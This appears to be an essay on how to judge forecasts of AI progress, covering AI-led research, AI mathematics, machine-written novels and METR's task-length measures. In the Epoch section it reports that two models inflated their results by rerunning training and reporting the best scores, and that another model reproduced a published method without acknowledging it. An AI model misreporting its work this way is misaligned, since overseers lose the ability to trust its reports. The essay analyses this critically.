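Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own solutions. Peer review is unreliable even without these problems. Kirgis and colleagues note that when the NeurIPS conference sent the same submissions to two separate committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Still, a 1 and a 2 are not borderline scores. A more serious objection here is that an industrial R&D team doesn't need publishable originality and might be very happy with an unexciting method that worked 5% better.

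*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test closer to this. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on specialised processors and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model. Neither model had seen a recent human paper with a successful method, so Epoch could measure how much of that method's gain each achieved independently. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%, but its method slowed down training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time. The model seems to have achieved this gain by copying older techniques. Fable 5's technique didn't help.

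Both models claimed more than this. They had repeated almost identical training runs and reported the better scores, although their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the results. Selecting scores this way can make a useless method look good. If scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. A judge who relied on the models' write-ups would have credited them with an invention.

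Two newer models had probably been trained on the human paper but still could not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra did best. It partly reconstructed the published method but did not acknowledge doing so. Models are improving quickly, and Owen and Bye think those they tested did far better than models from a year earlier would have. But the weakness remained in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

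### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery from its new biology laboratory. About 950 agents running on its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system, with repeats resembling those of CRISPR, in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic says the agents did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that, according to the company, human scientists do all the physical work in the laboratory. This is close to the moderate scenario, in which an AI decides what to look for and people do the bench work.

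Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then said that the finding was essentially the same as his team's unpublished work. The team had been studying these enzymes for four years and had shared its research with Claude while using it. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, according to a New York Times report that The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

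The scenario depends on whether Claude had help finding the enzymes, and not much on who found them first. If Claude found them without help, it had the ability to find them, even if a team in Copenhagen had done so years earlier. If it had the Copenhagen team's data, the 21 hours would be misleading, since the search would have started from four years of other people's work. If a biologist who knew where to look helped it, the biologist would have been running the research, with the AI as a very fast assistant.

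Outsiders can't tell from an announcement whether an AI system runs a laboratory. King proposes that every scientific claim made by such a system should come with a record of the evidence, the experiments and the reasons for choosing them. King also wants the record to distinguish the human contributions from the machine's. Such a record would make Mestre's suspicion fairly easy to check.

No one can yet say whether the discovery is an improvement, a revolution or neither, because the enzymes' function was still unknown at the announcement.

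### Mathematics without a laboratory

The three scenarios seem to give AI a progressively larger role in research, but mathematics has not followed this order. In the first scenario, breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run labs. In the second, improvements are made with AI, and in the third, AI creates game-changing technologies.

Progress began roughly as expected, with the kind of improvements the scenario describes. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system slightly improved the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

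The next results were much larger. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can break down, with a tiny part of the fluid flowing infinitely fast. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes this as the second solution to a Millennium Prize Problem. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* covered an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. Human experts had been able to work through the proof.

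A proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes a statement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he had found it "working with Claude". Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts the proof's length at 17 million lines. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that all the steps were valid. Nobody has yet read the proof in the ordinary way. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called a "travesty", ran to more than 250,000 pages.

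These results are hard to place in any of the three scenarios. They contradict the slow scenario if mathematics counts as science, since AI has contributed to major breakthroughs. But they don't establish the moderate scenario's claim, because no system ran a laboratory or improved a solar cell. They don't match the rapid scenario either, since a theorem isn't a technology. FRI apparently assumed that an AI able to make breakthroughs would already be able to make improvements in a laboratory.

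Part of the explanation is that a computer can check a proof. Lean will reject a wrong argument however confidently the AI presents it, and repeating the check doesn't improve the result. The training runs in Epoch's test gave slightly different scores each time, which allowed both models to deceive others, and perhaps themselves, about their results. A-Lab's X-ray patterns needed expert interpretation. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that AI can run a laboratory than it seems, though it makes it hard to argue that AI systems lack the necessary intelligence.

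Checking a proof doesn't reveal who deserves credit for it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to a more promising one and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That sounds like a collaboration, the word the moderate scenario uses for AI's role. FRI provided a panel of mathematicians to judge how much the AI had contributed for its Millennium Prize question, but the scenario question has no such provision for laboratories.

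### A test for two judges

Two judges would be more likely to agree if they had a procedure to follow, such as this one:

1. Before the work starts, an R&D team registers a practical goal, a way to measure success, a budget and safety limits with an outside body.
2. The AI system then designs the experiments, interprets the results and decides what to do next. People may handle and repair equipment, and may stop anything dangerous. They keep a log of everything they tell the system, and the project fails if anyone suggests what to try or what a result means.
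3. The result beats the best published one on the registered measure, and an independent laboratory reproduces it.
4. The project takes no more than half the time that outside specialists estimated, in advance, for a good human team of 2025.
5. The system does this in at least as many of ten registered projects as the specialists expected of the human team.

The factor of two and the ten projects are arbitrary, but judges who accepted them would rarely have to argue about the words "autonomous" and "rapid". The fifth condition is meant to stop a company from publishing one success and hiding nine failures. A-Lab would fail the third condition if its critics are right. OpenAI and Ginkgo's system might meet the third, but it could not meet the fifth with a single project. Anthropic's enzyme search could not be judged without a registered goal and a log.

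The test has no upper limit, so it would not separate the moderate scenario from the rapid one. It would also miss everything in mathematics and any discovery that nobody could have specified in advance, which includes most of the famous ones. In fusion research, a single component might take longer to test than the time left before the vote. Because FRI asks only whether a capability exists, a company might have an AI system that could pass easily but never enter it. The panel in December 2030 will probably have to judge from a few impressive projects, most of them described by the companies that ran them.

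## When is a machine-written novel good enough?

In FRI's moderate scenario, AI can draft 100,000-word novels "solid enough" for mainstream publishers in 2025 to release with typical levels of editing. FRI relies on publishers' judgement because nobody can measure a novel the way an independent laboratory can measure whether a new solar cell outlasts the old one.

A novel of that length fills roughly 350 printed pages. The standard is otherwise modest. Publishers reject many solid novels because they have just bought a similar one or doubt that it would sell, so a rejection doesn't prove that a manuscript wasn't good enough. FRI also doesn't require a system to write in more than one genre. A system that could write only romances would arguably qualify, because mainstream publishers release plenty of them.

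### What editors normally fix

FRI doesn't say how much editing is typical, but the amount must be less than the "heavy human rewriting" that novels in the slow scenario need because of plot holes and drifting style.

Editing at a publishing house usually has several stages. An editor first tells the author what is wrong with the book as a whole, such as a slow middle or an unconvincing ending. Later, someone edits the prose line by line, and a copy-editor corrects the grammar and catches inconsistencies, such as a change in a character's eye colour. The author does most of the rewriting, and it is normal for an editor to ask a novelist to drop a subplot and write a new final third.

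To judge whether the editing was typical, it is therefore more useful to ask who writes the new words than to count how many change. If an AI can improve the draft from an editor's letter, the human has done only an editor's job, even if half of the text is different. The book belongs to the slow scenario if a person has to write the new chapters.

Sometimes a publisher changes very little. Unpublished's *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year* compares the self-published text of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel, with Hachette UK's edition. Hachette had copy-edited the book and added one section and a bonus short story. Its editors apparently didn't suspect that AI might have written part of it, although at least one of them must have read it line by line.

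The kind of error also matters. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contradictions in AI-written stories into 19 types. A copy-editor can fix some of these, such as an inconsistency in a character's appearance, by changing a single word. Others, such as an abandoned plot line or an event without a cause, may need new chapters. Two drafts with the same number of errors could therefore be rated differently, one as slow progress and the other as moderate.

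### Four ways to judge a manuscript

| Test | What it would show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring editors accept the book without knowing who wrote it | A publisher would take it and edit it as usual | Editors turn down good books for commercial reasons |
| Readers prefer it to a human text without knowing which is which | It is at least as enjoyable as its rival | A publishable book can lose to a better one |
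| It sells well | People want to buy it | Sales also depend on price, publicity and the name on the cover |
| Critics or prize juries praise it | It has literary distinction | Most published novels would fail |

The first test is closest to FRI's wording, which is about what publishers could release. The last is closer to the rapid scenario, which involves prize-calibre books. The other two measure popularity, and an ordinary publishable novel doesn't have to be popular.

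For the moderate scenario, a machine-written novel would only have to be acceptable to readers, even if they preferred human-written ones. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers compared human and AI translations of 15 book excerpts, each about 8,000 words long. They said whether each version would be acceptable as a published translation and which they preferred. They found the AI translations "fine" but still preferred the human ones.

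### The best-seller milestone

An older forecasting question judges machine-written fiction by its sales. The research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, in a project led by Katja Grace. One milestone in the surveys is AI writing a novel or short story good enough to reach the *New York Times* best-seller list. In 2016, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2049.

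According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 researchers took part in the 2023 survey, about 15% of those contacted. Most questions went to a random 5–50% of participants, so the forecast for any one milestone comes from far fewer than 2,778 people.

The best-seller milestone is harder than the scenario's standard in one way, since most published novels never get near the list. It is easier in others, because a short story would qualify and there is no limit on editing. The words "good enough" seem meant to exclude the effects of fame and marketing, but a best-seller list records only sales, which don't show how a book would have sold without publicity. A celebrity could get a dull AI-written thriller onto the list, and an AI could write publishable novels for years without producing a best-seller, so a forecast for one of these achievements is a poor substitute for a forecast of the other.

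### Readers' choices between short passages

The best-known experiment on the quality of AI fiction, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), used blind comparisons. Twenty-eight writers from leading American postgraduate programmes in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. They were given 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. Three AI models received the same instructions.

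In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. The 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The trained writers never judged their own work.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
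|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, for quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, for likeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, for quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, for likeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

These percentages look less dramatic than the paper's odds ratios. For example, the trained writers' ratio for the quality of fine-tuned AI was 1.87, which sounds like a preference of nearly two to one. But it compares the odds of choosing the AI passage, *p*/(1 − *p*), with the odds of choosing the human one, (1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the first by the second gives

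(*p*/(1 − *p*))²

so a ratio of 1.87 corresponds to a probability of about 58%, which is also the figure in the paper. The percentages for prompted AI in the table come from applying this formula to the paper's ratios.

Trained writers rejected the prompted passages almost three times out of four, while general readers slightly preferred them to the human passages. Acquiring editors probably judge writing more like the trained writers do, though part of their job is to guess what general readers will buy.

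The general readers also barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. One general reader's verdict is therefore very weak evidence, and a test of this kind needs hundreds of people. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

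The experiment may slightly overstate how well the AI compares with human writers, because the humans were imitating somebody else for $75 a passage, and people don't usually produce their best work that way. On the other hand, the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now very old. Their poor results with trained writers are weak evidence of what a model of late 2026 could do from a prompt.

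### From 450 words to 100,000

A 450-word passage is less than half a percent of the novel in the scenario, and the participants knew in advance what had to happen in it. The experiment therefore tested whether AI can write good sentences in a given voice, but not whether it can invent a plot or decide how a book should end. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a short passage isolates the voice and quality that a writer must sustain in a longer work. They acknowledge that the models of the time could not do this across thousands of words without help.

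A bad result on a single page probably carries over to a whole novel better than a good one. Readers who dislike a page of someone's prose are unlikely to enjoy 350 pages of it, but readers who like a page may still dislike the novel, because some faults appear only at length. These include plot holes and unusual metaphors that work once but may irritate readers by the fortieth use.

Researchers have therefore begun to test longer stories, mostly with AI models as judges. Li and colleagues gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Errors of fact and chronology were the most common, and the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) tested stories of up to 100,000 words, the length in the scenario.

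Wan and Chen's system first plans the book and then writes it chapter by chapter. After each chapter, it updates structured notes on where the characters are, what they know, what has happened, and which plot threads are unresolved, such as a mystery. It can also search earlier chapters and correct them. Wan and Chen compared it with a simpler method that rewrites a summary after each chapter, which tends to lose details that later chapters need.

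With the notes, stories of 100,000 words had about 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. With the summaries, the rate was 11.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Encouragingly, the rate didn't rise much with length, but even with the notes, a full novel would have about 70 contradictions. A copy-editor could correct that many if they were details such as eye colour, but if they were broken plot lines, the novel would have to be started again.

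How seriously to take the number 70 depends on the judge. Both benchmarks tested an older story-writing system called DOME. Li and colleagues' judge found about one error per 10,000 words in its stories, while Wan and Chen's found between 7 and 17, depending on the model used and the counting method. The teams may have run DOME on different models, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. To interpret the 70, one would have to run the same judge on published human novels, which also contain mistakes.

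AI judges also miss more errors as books get longer. When Wan and Chen had a judge read entire stories made by an earlier version of their system, the reported error rate fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by a similar amount again at 100,000. It fell because the judge couldn't list every contradiction in such a long text, not because the writing had improved. They fixed this by asking the judge to report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while checking those words against everything before them.

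Their measure of writing quality is less informative. The 100,000-word novels scored 9.2 out of 10, but those written with the summaries scored about 9.0 even though they contained more contradictions. The judge also came from the same family as one of the writing models, and models tend to rate their own family's writing higher. A 9.2 from this judge therefore doesn't show that an editor would finish the book.

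A model that writes good prose may still fail to keep a novel consistent. Pageshift Entertainment, a company that develops AI for fiction, trained a fairly small model on about 6,000 public-domain books. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary AI assistants write dull fiction because their developers train them to be honest and clear, while novelists need liars, misunderstandings and unreliable narrators. The researchers report that their model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality, but it became less consistent over a long book, and some long runs ended in repetition. Even with a good first chapter, such a draft would fit the slow scenario's phrase "heavy human rewriting" well.

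Another fault shows only across several manuscripts. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories that humans and several AI models wrote from the same prompts, and could identify the AI stories by their narrative choices even after differences in surface style were removed. An editor who reads thirty AI manuscripts may start to find them repetitive, even if these choices wouldn't matter in any one of them.

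### The best of fifty drafts

Suppose that 5% of a system's drafts are good enough to publish with typical editing, and that someone asks it for 50. The chance that at least one is good enough is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The developer could publish the best draft and say truthfully that an AI wrote it, although the system fails 19 times out of 20.

Wan and Chen's novels cost about $1.32 each in computing with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so 50 would cost about $66. The trained writers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues would charge about $25,000 for one manuscript of this length. Reading the drafts is a much greater burden than generating them. At 250 words a minute, one draft takes nearly seven hours to read and 50 take more than 330, and the reader also needs the taste to recognise the good one.

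If that person is a human editor, it is doubtful whether the system "writes publishable novels" in the scenario's sense. The reliability condition compares the AI with people who write novels professionally, and a professional who delivered an acceptable book one time in twenty would not keep getting contracts. Publishers have always read many bad manuscripts to find a good one, but those manuscripts come from anyone who submits, not only from professionals.

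The answer changes if the system does the choosing itself. A system that secretly writes 50 drafts and reliably hands over a good one has the capability. But choosing is difficult when good drafts are rare. Suppose that an AI reader approves 90% of the good drafts and only 10% of the bad ones:

| | Good drafts | Bad drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Out of 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Approved by the AI reader | 45 | 95 |

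Of the 140 drafts the AI reader approves, only 45 (32%) are good. For 90% to be good, it would have to approve the same 45 good drafts but only 5 of the 950 bad ones, instead of 95. A judge is probably not that discerning if it gives nearly the same score to two methods when one makes many more contradictions.

The 92% also assumes that the drafts succeed or fail independently. In practice, a model's drafts may all share the same flaw, such as a weak ending. In the extreme case, the system always succeeds with 5% of story ideas and never with the rest. Fifty drafts of one idea then have a 5% chance of including a good one, the same as a single draft.

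A published success is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. According to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a report by the AI writing software company Entangled Text, the novelist Coral Hart told *The Guardian* that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names. Even if only 5% were good, a writer with that output would have 18 or 19 good books, and anyone who saw only those would think the software was excellent. Hart's own success rate may be much higher.

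### Novels of uncertain authorship

In 2026 several publishers faced the possibility that they had already bought AI-written novels. In March, Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl* after a detector flagged it as about 78% AI-generated. *StoryScope* calls it the first commercially published novel cancelled over AI allegations.

A bigger case followed in July. Fourteen bidders competed for Jerry Falade's debut crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and Minotaur Books won with an offer of more than $2 million for two books. Falade's agents then withdrew the novel. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) quotes them as saying they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved". Falade says that the story, characters and voice are his own and that he has dated drafts, notes and messages to prove it. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human*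 (2026) points out that nobody has shown that a machine wrote the book.

The other cases are similarly unresolved. Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026) reports that Orélien denies using AI in his award-winning novel *C'était ça ou mourir*. The AI allegations and separate claims of plagiarism took the novel out of the running for the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize. His publisher, Boréal, later cut ties with him after an outside analysis found traces of AI in the metadata of some files. But Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) adds that Boréal could not establish how he had used AI. In November an agent withdrew Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's *Wild Horse Country*, which had attracted several foreign offers, because a publisher's detector had flagged it. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she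 used AI to write book* reports that she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that she wrote it herself.

Whether these books are evidence that AI has met the moderate standard depends on who wrote them. Editors chose them, in Falade's case with great enthusiasm, before anyone questioned who wrote them, so if a machine wrote one, it passed something very like the blind editors' test. If the named author wrote it, the sale is not evidence about AI. If the author used AI for some of the work, the sale is evidence about AI only if we know which parts the AI did.

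Detectors can't settle whether AI wrote a novel. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the detector Pangram recognised 97% of passages from prompted AI models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models, so a passage it doesn't flag could easily be AI-written. Pangram flagged none of the 150 human passages, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, publishers who checked hundreds of short samples would wrongly accuse several authors. A whole novel gives a detector more text to examine, but the detector judges the prose and can't identify who thought of the plot.

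The withdrawals aren't evidence that the books were bad, either, since no editor seems to have changed their mind about the prose. Publishers have other reasons to refuse a machine-written novel. For example, American copyright law doesn't protect machine-generated text without enough human authorship. Judges should ignore refusals made for such reasons, because the scenario is about capability.

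### What the judge knows

The panel in December 2030 will usually know that a machine wrote the novel, and this may affect its opinion, though it is unclear how much. All the comparisons by Chakrabarty and colleagues were blind, and they say a separate experiment is needed to test whether readers' preferences would stay the same after disclosure. The obvious design is to give two groups of readers the same passage and tell only one group that an AI wrote it.

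Judges in a blind test may still recognise machine writing and mark it down. Among the prompted passages, trained writers were much less likely to choose those that the detector rated most machine-like. They may instead have disliked the clichés, which the researchers estimate explained about 16% of the effect. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect and many of the clichés.

Hidden human help would bias the result in the AI's favour. A person could supply the outline, pick the best of ten versions of each chapter and rewrite the worst pages, then present the book as machine-written to advertise the software. The Bookseller's *New literary prize Prix Pascal launches in France* describes a competition for manuscripts written with AI whose entrants must disclose their tools and methods, which could discourage such concealment. But entrants who want to win have a reason to leave things out, so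 a complete log of prompts and edits would be more convincing than a statement.

A fairer test would use drafts that nobody had selected. An outside body could give the AI system one-paragraph briefs for 20 novels and keep the first complete draft of each. It would mix these with 20 manuscripts by professional novelists, as they stood when mainstream publishers bought them in 2025. Experienced editors would say which of the 40 they could publish after their usual editing. If they accepted the AI's drafts about as often as the human ones, the system would meet the standard for both quality and reliability.

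Each editor would need about 270 hours for the reading, which is a lot but much less than it takes to test a robo-taxi. Recruiting the editors might be harder, because they would have to know the standards of 2025 well without having seen any of the 20 human manuscripts. In a small industry, good editors may well have read some of those manuscripts, or even bid for them.

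## When can a complex project be left to AI under human supervision?

Two of the moderate scenario's claims are about delegating longer work to AI. One covers almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, and the other covers multiday operational projects. A client can usually test a program before paying for it, but an operational project is harder to check in time because the software may have already spent the money and annoyed the suppliers before an executive reads the final report.

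Neither claim specifies how much help a person may give. This matters because almost any AI system can complete a complex project if a competent human corrects it often enough.

### Three degrees of supervision

A supervisor can approve every step in advance, check the work at agreed milestones, or check only the result. Suppose a company asks an AI to organise an office move. With step-by-step approval, a manager reads and approves every email to a removal firm before the AI sends it. With milestones, the manager approves the choice of firm, the contract and the timetable. If the manager checks only the result, they visit the new office after the move to see whether the desks have arrived.

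The same system could succeed under the first arrangement and fail under the last. It also matters who fixes the errors. If the manager points out that the boardroom table won't fit in the lift and the AI hires a crane, the AI has still organised the move, but if the manager has to arrange the crane, the manager has done part of the job.

For the programming jobs, the natural standard is how a client supervises a freelancer. The client writes a brief, answers questions, perhaps looks at an early version, and asks for changes at the end. Most clients can't fix the code themselves, so an AI that needs two rounds of comments could meet the claim, but one that needs a programmer to repair its work could not. For operational projects, the executive would presumably approve the budget and the largest commitments and little else.

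AI companies already delegate in several of these ways. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. This sounds close to the moderate scenario, but a person could still be doing the hardest part of each task, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

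### What supervision costs

Suppose a 40-hour job has five eight-hour stages, and an AI gets each stage right 80% of the time. If the stages succeed or fail independently, the AI has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting the whole job right. The table shows how many hours a person would spend on the job under different arrangements, if it takes two hours to write the instructions, 20 hours to approve 200 small steps, an hour to review each stage and three hours to review a finished job.

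| Supervision | Instructions | Checking | Repairs by a person | Total | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | 2 | 20 | 2 | 24 | 16 |
| Milestones; a person redoes failed stages | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| Milestones; the AI redoes failed stages | 2 | 6.25 | 0 | 8.25 | 31.75 |
| Result only; a person redoes a failed job | 2 | 3 | 27 | 32 | 8 |

In the second row, one stage in five fails on average, so the person does eight hours of repairs. In the third, each stage takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, and the person reviews every attempt. The last row takes a lot of the person's time because two-thirds of the jobs fail and the person has to start again from scratch.

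For the last arrangement, the expected saving is

*qH* − *c*

where *q* is the chance that the whole job is right, *H* is the hours it would take a person, and *c* is the hours spent on instructions and checks. With *H* = 40 and *c* = 5, the AI saves time whenever *q* is above 12.5%. An AI that fails at most five-day jobs can therefore be well worth using, and heavy use is weak evidence of reliability. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of AI agents at $2,400 a day in October, according to The Rundown AI, which would make sense even if the agents often failed.

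The saving of eight hours per job assumes that the supervisor notices every failure. Suppose the supervisor misses one in ten, and each missed failure later loses 200 hours, perhaps because a billing program overcharges customers for a month. The expected loss is about 13 hours per job. Skipping the rework on missed failures offsets some of this, but the saving of eight hours still becomes a loss of nearly three.

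A second attempt is often less likely to succeed than the first, but the third row also assumes they are equally likely to. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, had an agent running on GPT-5 repeatedly attempt tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Asking again helps only with the mixed group, and a person has to repair the work on tasks the agent always fails.

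### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. *Length* means how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and METR later enlarged the set. It works like this:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can check.
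2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs four hours and another nine, the task's length is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to estimate the chance of success at each length.
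5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people three hours. Agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. A long list of small tasks doesn't count as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, and by the same logic a five-day programming job made up of forty unrelated fixes would be much easier than a five-day job on one difficult bug.

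METR's tasks suit the freelance claim fairly well because the professionals start each task new to the project, as a freelancer would. But most paid work has vaguer instructions and no automatic test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of by an algorithm.

Even on clean tasks, 80% is not what the moderate scenario means by "almost all". If METR measures length on a logarithmic scale, as it does, the curve can be written

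*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that an agent's 80% horizon is 3.1 hours and its 50% horizon is five times as long. The same curve would then put its 95% horizon at about 30 minutes and its 99% horizon at under five minutes. These last two numbers are only extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

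FRI's standard is the professional of 2025, who also sometimes fails. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%. An 80% success rate may therefore be closer to the human rate under test conditions than it sounds. Outside a test, though, a freelancer who gets stuck can ask the client a question or take another day.

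### From three hours to forty

In May 2026 METR published an early result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The roughly 40 hours in the freelance claim is 13 times as long, a difference of 3.7 doublings.

How long it takes to close the gap depends on how fast horizons double. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November update that they are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would close the gap by the middle of 2027. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the pace between 2019 and 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, which would close it in the middle of 2028. If "almost all" means 95% and the curve keeps the shape assumed above, the gap is 6.3 doublings, and the two dates become spring 2028 and late 2029. On tasks like METR's, even the slower trend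 would therefore meet the claim before the end of 2030.

The measurements are much less certain than these dates make them look. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that relatively few of its tasks tested the limits of the latest models, and warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). ErnestScribbler found that systematic errors in the human task times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time hardly changed. At the recent pace, an error of that size would shift the dates by only about four months.

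Equal multiples of task length don't always represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, so this is less of a problem for the step from three hours to forty.

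METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is presumably a 50% horizon, meaning that the models fail about half of the tasks of that length. Clients would not keep hiring a freelancer with that failure rate, so the result does not establish the freelance claim.

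The models also did much worse when success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Operational projects probably involve more such judgement than programming jobs do. For example, no automatic test can establish whether a supplier's excuse is believable.

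### What happens with real requests

OpenAI has measured how often its agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them. In October 2026, without human intervention, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over this period, so the success rates may have risen because the researchers became better at choosing what to delegate.

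An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), shows how much supervision affects such numbers. Over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Counting only unassisted successes would have cut the success rate for these tasks by more than half. Two honest judges could therefore report very different success rates for the same agents, depending on whether they counted assisted successes.

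Success also varied by kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). An AI with this profile might be a very useful colleague, but it couldn't do almost all of either kind of work.

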